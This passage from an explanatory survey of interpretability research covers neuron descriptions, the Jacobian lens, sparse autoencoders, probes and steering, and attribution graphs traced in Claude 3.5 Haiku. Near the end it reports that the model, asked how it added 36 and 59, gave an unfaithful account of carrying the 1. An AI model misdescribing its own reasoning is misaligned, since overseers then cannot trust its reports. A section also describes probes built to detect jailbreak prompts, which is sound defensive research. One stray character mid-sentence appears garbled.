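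The percentage also depends on the auditor's threshold for counting an activation. Suppose that, across 1,000 tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 on five tokens about the Titanic, 3 on 45 tokens about other ships, and 0 on the rest. An auditor who counts activations above half the maximum sees only the five Titanic tokens. One who counts the top 5% sees all 50 ship tokens and has to decide whether "the Titanic and other ships" is one job or two.

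The real Titanic neuron also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and a Donald Trump neuron activates weakly for MAGA hats. Cammarata says that lowering the threshold mostly adds related things like these, and warns against treating the 90% as a precise score. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures among their strong activations. This standard is looser because a neuron with several related functions would meet it.

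Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern, then picks up related patterns during training, and then patterns related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives a longer chain from an image model, which starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and continues to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

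A person could connect almost any two things this way with enough intermediate steps. The idea therefore needs evidence from training, where researchers can check whether the neuron learned to detect "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports watching neurons develop during training and says the pattern has held everywhere so far. Even if it always does, a reader who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself". Recursive generalization makes such neurons less arbitrary without shortening their descriptions.

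### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied the measurements that the essay lacked. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the MLP part of each layer into many small blocks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert runs for every token.

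They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

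That is a small effect for removing 92.2% of the activations, but removing the weakest ones does the least damage, because an activation close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The 320 neurons that remain also differ from token to token, so the test does not identify any neurons the model could do without. An average over all text can also hide serious damage to a skill that few passages require. The test also left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

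Next, Tigges and colleagues looked at what each neuron does. For each of a neuron's activations, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped the activations by similar connections rather than by topic, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect on the model. One exception is a neuron that mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare tornado mode. This grouping avoids the mistake with the "John" neuron, because activations on different topics end up in the same mode if the model uses the neuron the same way for both.

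Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes the test easier, because even a vague description such as "places in the American West" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a random web page. Passages about Utah, or passages that mention Colorado but don't activate the neuron, would be a much stricter test.

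Accuracy of 95% also means less for rare events. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case it finds.

However, the test is not trivial. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a similar task with 100 neurons at a time, using ten texts that activated each neuron and ten that did not. For an ordinary small transformer, the accuracy works out to only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the difference from Goodfire's 95% surely comes from better models writing the descriptions, and some may come from the networks themselves.

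The simulation test is closer to a test of faithfulness. The researchers first measured how much ablating a neuron worsened the model's predictions. They then replaced the neuron's real activations with the judge's guesses, made from the description alone. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss on some passages from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible simulation would lower it to 2.02. Then 0.08 is recoverable, and guesses that recover 73% of it lower the loss to about 2.04.

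This percentage makes the guesses look better in two ways. It leaves out any damage beyond the ceiling, which in this example is a fifth of the total. It also compares the guesses with setting the neuron to zero in passages where it would have been strongly active. If the real values were 8, 9 and 10, guessing 9 every time would repair most of the harm, so a description can do well by roughly predicting when the neuron is active, without capturing how strongly.

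In the third test, a model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most impressive of the three results, because a description that just happened to fit the known examples would be unlikely to help a model write such text.

All of this applies mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are also most precise in those ranges. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

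The results also depend on the text used in the tests. testingthewaters objects that people want interpretability mostly for situations nobody has seen before, and wants the tests repeated on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, on the instructions that companies give their chatbots, and on puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. A description saying that a neuron detects Colorado might well fail that test on a passage about Colorado.

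### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, instead studied what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to read out the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

A Jacobian is a table of rates. In this case each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in an earlier layer's residual stream changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many prompts, and over the current token and the ones after it. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, writes the result as

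J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where h is a vector from the earlier layer, norm is a rescaling step, and W is the model's own table for converting the final residual stream into a score for every token. In the replication, J for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The output is a ranking of words. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page shows a Qwen model working out how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The question never names the animal, but "spiders" is at the top of the ranking.

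Shone and Dunlap applied the lens to the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. This shows which words the neuron tends to promote. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and used the results to answer three long-standing objections to studying neurons.

One objection to describing individual neurons is that they respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A much larger share of neurons could still respond to unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The finding suggests that earlier studies overestimated the problem by looking only at inputs. Describing the inputs is still necessary, because a person who knows only that a neuron promotes "John" can't tell when it will do so.

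When Shone and Dunlap moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This is evidence against another objection, that each layer might represent concepts in its own way. If that were so, a direction meaning "John" in layer 10 would mean something else in layer 20, and people would need a separate dictionary for every layer.

The last objection is that facts appear to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap largely confirmed this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a person trying to explain why a model answers "Paris" could read the neurons' contributions one by one, but there would be a lot of them, and no single one would be decisive.

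Weaknesses in the J-lens also affect these results. Because J is an average, a neuron's effect in a particular prompt may differ from the one the lens shows. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. The lens also translates everything into single tokens. A neuron that tracked how deeply a clause was nested would have no obvious word to promote, so the 1% count could easily miss a second job of that kind.

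### How many neurons a person would have to read

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises criticism that MIT Technology Review collected from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall outlook. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

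Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the essay does not offer a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues published their measurements about three weeks later. Hilton's is harder to answer. There is no agreed way to measure what share of a model people understand, so 0.01% is only a rough figure. But it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a person could know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still have no idea how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a particular answer.

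inneratom-ai put numbers on that problem. The 23-model study allowed each model the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's paper. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that they have no separate experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
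|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell by less than half while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At five seconds each, a person would need about 400 hours to read the 286,000 descriptions for a single token.

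The comparison is somewhat unfair to large models, because their loss is lower to begin with. 2.9% of it is therefore a smaller amount, and they have to stay closer to their original predictions. Also, most questions about a model concern one behaviour and don't require explaining everything the model does at a token. For a specific behaviour such as subject-verb agreement, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give explanations as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. But the trend is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a whole model, and better descriptions of neurons won't reverse it.

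inneratom-ai also raises a doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look unusually selective, but each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. The study did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, whose router pays much less attention to which token it is handling. A test of the 90% estimate itself is planned.

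*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some evidence on the question of combinations, which Cammarata left open. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many transcoder features were essentially single neurons, and strong neuron activations were about as easy to interpret as the features. The other features varied between training runs, which is a reason to be wary of them. But they included many interpretable concepts that do not correspond to any single neuron, so a complete set of neuron descriptions would leave those concepts out.

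## Sparse autoencoders: translating activations into a dictionary of features

A concept without its own neuron may still have its own direction in activation space. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most widely used way to look for such directions. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions.

### Training a dictionary

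An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, and the decoder rebuilds x from those strengths as well as it can. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z is the list of strengths, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b_pre and b_enc are constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually with length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

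loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the strengths, and it penalizes descriptions that use many features.

Suppose that activations consist of only two numbers, one for how French something is and one for how much it is a city. The SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). One possible encoder is

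z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 4⁄3 x₁)

z₃ = ReLU(5⁄3 x₁ + 5⁄4 x₂ − 5)

| Word | Activation | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baguette | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| Tokyo | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| Paris | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

All three reconstructions are exact. A different encoder could also have reconstructed Paris exactly, using 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second. But if λ is 0.1, the sparsity penalty for that description is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, while the penalty for using the third feature alone is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training pushes the SAE towards the third feature.

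The penalty makes the strengths come out too small. Reducing the strength from 5 to 4.95 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. Newer designs avoid this. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across many tokens, so that some tokens can have more than others.

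A person would probably call the third feature "French city", but the loss doesn't measure meaning, so it would be just as low if the features were unreadable. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing. Researchers therefore have to label the features afterwards, usually by having language models write and score descriptions, as they do for neurons.

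### From 4,000 features to 34 million

In 2023 Anthropic trained SAEs on the one-layer model whose neurons its rater had found hard to interpret. The SAEs split the model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which were much easier to interpret. A year later the company trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Only about 12 million of them were alive, meaning they activated on at least some text. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die during training without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% by initializing the encoder better and adding a training term that put dead features to use.

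Training a small dictionary takes little compute. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in about 12 hours each on a single graphics processor. But the compute needed grows faster than the dictionary. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The compute per token also grows roughly in proportion to n, so a dictionary ten times as large takes about 10^1.65, or 45 times, as much compute to train fully. Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

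### What the reconstruction leaves out

To test how much an SAE misses, researchers swap its reconstructions in for a layer's activations and measure the model's loss. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss with the activations set to zero. By this measure, OpenAI's largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

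The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because it compares the SAE with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which wrecks a model. Suppose the normal loss is 2.00 and the loss with zeros is 12.00. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 9.82 / 10 = 98.2%, although 0.18 is a large difference between two language models. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The drop in performance is smaller than that figure suggests, since loss falls slowly as compute grows, but it came from replacing the activations at only one point in the network.

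Larger dictionaries may not eliminate the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error that includes a part that remains however large the dictionary gets. With 32 active features, this part is about 20% of the variation in GPT-4's activations. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted a similar curve for one layer of a Gemma model with 9 billion weights that levels off at about 19%. Both figures are extrapolations. Some of the remaining error may be noise that no explanation needs to cover, but examining the features can't settle this because the error is what they fail to capture.

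*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to work better with its SAE. This narrows the gap in loss, but the explanation describes the adjusted model, which may compute its answers slightly differently from the original.

### Split, absorbed and missing concepts

The Paris example also illustrates a problem with the features themselves. The first feature looks like "French", and it would get a good score on baguettes, berets and Bordeaux wine. But it is 0 for Paris, because the "French city" feature has absorbed the information that Paris is French. Researchers call this absorption. A related problem is feature splitting, where a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary is split into many narrower features in a larger one. For example, a feature for cities can be split into features for French cities, Japanese cities and port cities.

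Both follow from the loss, which is lower when one specific feature is active than when two general ones are. An inactive feature therefore does not mean that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. For example, switching off the "French" feature to remove the model's knowledge that Paris is French would change nothing, because the feature was already off.

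Other concepts are missing from the dictionary altogether. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. Some directions were common and others rare, as concepts in real text are. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

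The reconstructions explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions the SAEs found were common ones. The most common 8% of directions in this data account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly all the directions. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200.

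Real networks may not be built from a fixed list of independent directions, so the percentages probably don't carry over to them. The bias towards common features probably does, since SAE training mainly reduces error on typical text. This bias is a problem for safety work, where the interesting concepts may rarely appear in the training data. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points also learn partly different features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each SAE uncovers the network's own list.

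### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the test that some saliency maps had failed. They took the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained SAEs on both the original and random versions.

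A language model described 100 features from each SAE. A judge model then used each description to classify whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that random networks do well because they still give the word "Titanic" the same starting vector each time, and their layers scramble that vector consistently. An SAE can therefore learn a "Titanic" feature, and a description of it will be accurate and easy to score even though the network has learned nothing.

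Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random networks, most features at every depth activated on only one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models, and they cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their result concerns the average score, which papers usually report.

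Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It nearly matched a normal SAE:

| | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
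| Editing facts without side effects | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a completely different target. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the features could still learn a lot. Freezing the directions entirely reduced the variance explained to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but concept detection hardly suffered. At one sparsity level, fully frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

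### Simple probes on a practical task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, and in 2025 it tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts used jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

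They trained both on about 4,000 labelled prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless test prompts also looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected the SAE features to do better on this test set, because a classifier built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

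Instead, the linear probe did better on new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it was noticeably worse than the probe on new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

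Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. They also drew on negative results from other groups when they decided to give SAE research lower priority. One came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers later wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were repeatedly fooled by promising SAE results until they found a strong enough alternative to compare with.

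Marks, who had worked on SAEs, objected to DeepMind's reading of its experiment. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might lose to a linear probe, because the test also depends on whether classifiers built from a few concepts generalise better. This objection seems right. A probe is also trained on labelled examples of what it has to find, while the SAE compresses the activations without any information about the task. But a user who needs to detect harmful prompts will still choose the probe.

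### Steering with features

SAE features can also change what a model does. To steer, researchers raise a feature's strength and add the difference to the activation:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

Adding only the difference keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. If a feature represents baseball, raising its activation should make the model generate text about baseball.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatic labels of those SAEs' own features, which should have favoured SAEs. In the detection task, a method had to recognise whether a text contained the concept. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction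 and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
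| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It needs no training and only 144 example texts per concept, and it beat SAEs on both tasks.

The two SAE rows show that many of the labels were poor. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under a different label. They acknowledge that the Neuronpedia labels often described single words and missed broader ideas. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however, and in detection it only matched counting words.

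In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled features by matching them to users' tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though it stayed below prompting.

The comparison favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum, while AxBench tested every method on a fixed list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Still, one finding supports SAEs, because features chosen only for being active on posts about a topic usually also made the model write about that topic. A label based only on what activates a feature could easily have failed to predict what the feature makes the model write.

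Like other interventions, steering can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a previously inactive pathway. They also report a 2026 benchmark on steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language, in which the difference-in-means method scored 84.5 when applied to ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

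### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

All these comparisons start from a concept someone has already named. *Position* (2025) argues that this is the wrong use for SAEs. A probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE produces candidate concepts without labels. The paper suggests using SAEs to find unexpected biases in a model's outputs, or unknown factors that predict a patient's health.

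In DeepMind's own project, for example, the team compared harmful and harmless prompts and noticed that one of the best features for telling them apart seemed to detect question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team doubts that it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. It corrected the data before training the final classifiers, so the winning linear probe was trained on data that an SAE had helped to fix.

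But simpler methods can make such discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without SAEs, for instance by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. An SAE's bias towards common features is also a bigger handicap in discovery than in detection, because a concept nobody has thought of is quite likely to be rare.

Marks thinks sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are most useful when people know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. In earlier work, Marks and coauthors trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together. They examined the SAE features that the classifier relied on and removed those about gender, without using any biographies that separated the two. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task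 was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks few other methods could work when there is no such shortcut.

### Better designs, and how to tell

Newer SAEs are designed to fix particular faults. Matryoshka SAEs put a small dictionary inside a larger one, often with several levels. The small dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so it has no room for features as narrow as "French city", and general features are more likely to stay general. Smith and colleagues described this as substantial progress on absorption. But the Matryoshka design did not solve the problem of rare features, since it was one of the three designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions in the artificial data.

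It is also hard to tell whether a new design is better. Most researchers rely on a set of tests called SAEBench, which Chanin (2026) audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Two of the tests remove the features most closely tied to a concept and check whether a classifier changes as it should. With 500 features removed, scores on these two tests got worse the longer an SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

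The other tests were more sensible but noisy. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On many of the rest, the best-scoring design changed with the starting point. A researcher who trained each design once could therefore publish an improvement that was due only to chance. The most reliable test of concepts used 113 datasets instead of the usual five, so larger tests would probably help.

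For now, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned probe for detecting a known concept and a direction taken straight from the activations for steering. Neurons, attention heads or transcoders may be more suitable for studying one specific computation. They consider an SAE worth the effort mainly when researchers want to explore a model without a fixed target or can reuse the same dictionary for many questions.

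## Tracing the steps of a computation

A list of active features does not show how a model got from one to the next. To trace those steps, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a way to draw such a circuit for a single output as an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the output and their effects on one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

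### A substitute for the MLP layers

SAEs are awkward for tracing the steps of a computation. Each SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, and an MLP layer sits between that point and the next SAE. In that layer, the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so its features connect the two sides of the layer.

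Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature gets its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

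Substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer produces a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test left out easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, but matching on half of the prompts is still not enough for the copy to explain the original.

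The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant called an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the copy works the same way, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder missed.

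### Drawing and pruning the graph

With those parts fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength times a constant weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5. Their effects are 3 and 2, so "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". The software works out such shares for every node in the graph. A tiny made-up graph might look like this:

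| Node | Sources of its input |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 50% "say Austin", 30% "Texas", 20% the word "Dallas" |
| "say Austin" | 60% "Texas", 40% "say a capital" |
| "Texas" | 70% the word "Dallas", 30% an error term |
| "say a capital" | 100% the word "capital" |

The influence of "Texas" on the output is the sum over both paths, 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The error term's influence is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.82 traces back to words in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this last number the replacement score. For a real graph, the software adds up paths of every length at once:

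B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is the table of shares, I is the identity matrix and B is the table of total influences. The shares ignore signs, so a feature that holds an answer back counts as much as one that promotes it.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The software keeps only the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes often remain.

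A person then labels the features and groups those that play the same part in that prompt. In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated them as one. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none was good enough.

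### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Together, these activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks weaker than the path through "Texas".

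All of this is a hypothesis about Haiku, because the graph comes from the corrected copy. The test is to change the same features in Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects:

| Change made in Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
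| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the California features by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas".

The swap is the most convincing of these tests. If the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not make it answer "Sacramento" while "Dallas" was still in the prompt. But the test does not rule out the memorised link, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both routes. When they swapped in places that are not US states, they sometimes had to add the new features much more strongly to change the answer.

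A graph can also contradict a model's own account of its reasoning. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that finds the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Yet when asked how it got 95, Claude gives the plausible but unfaithful explanation that it carried the 1, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

The interventions broadly supported the graph for addition, but not in every detail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model's output changed to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but it produced 91.

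### How often it works, and at what cost

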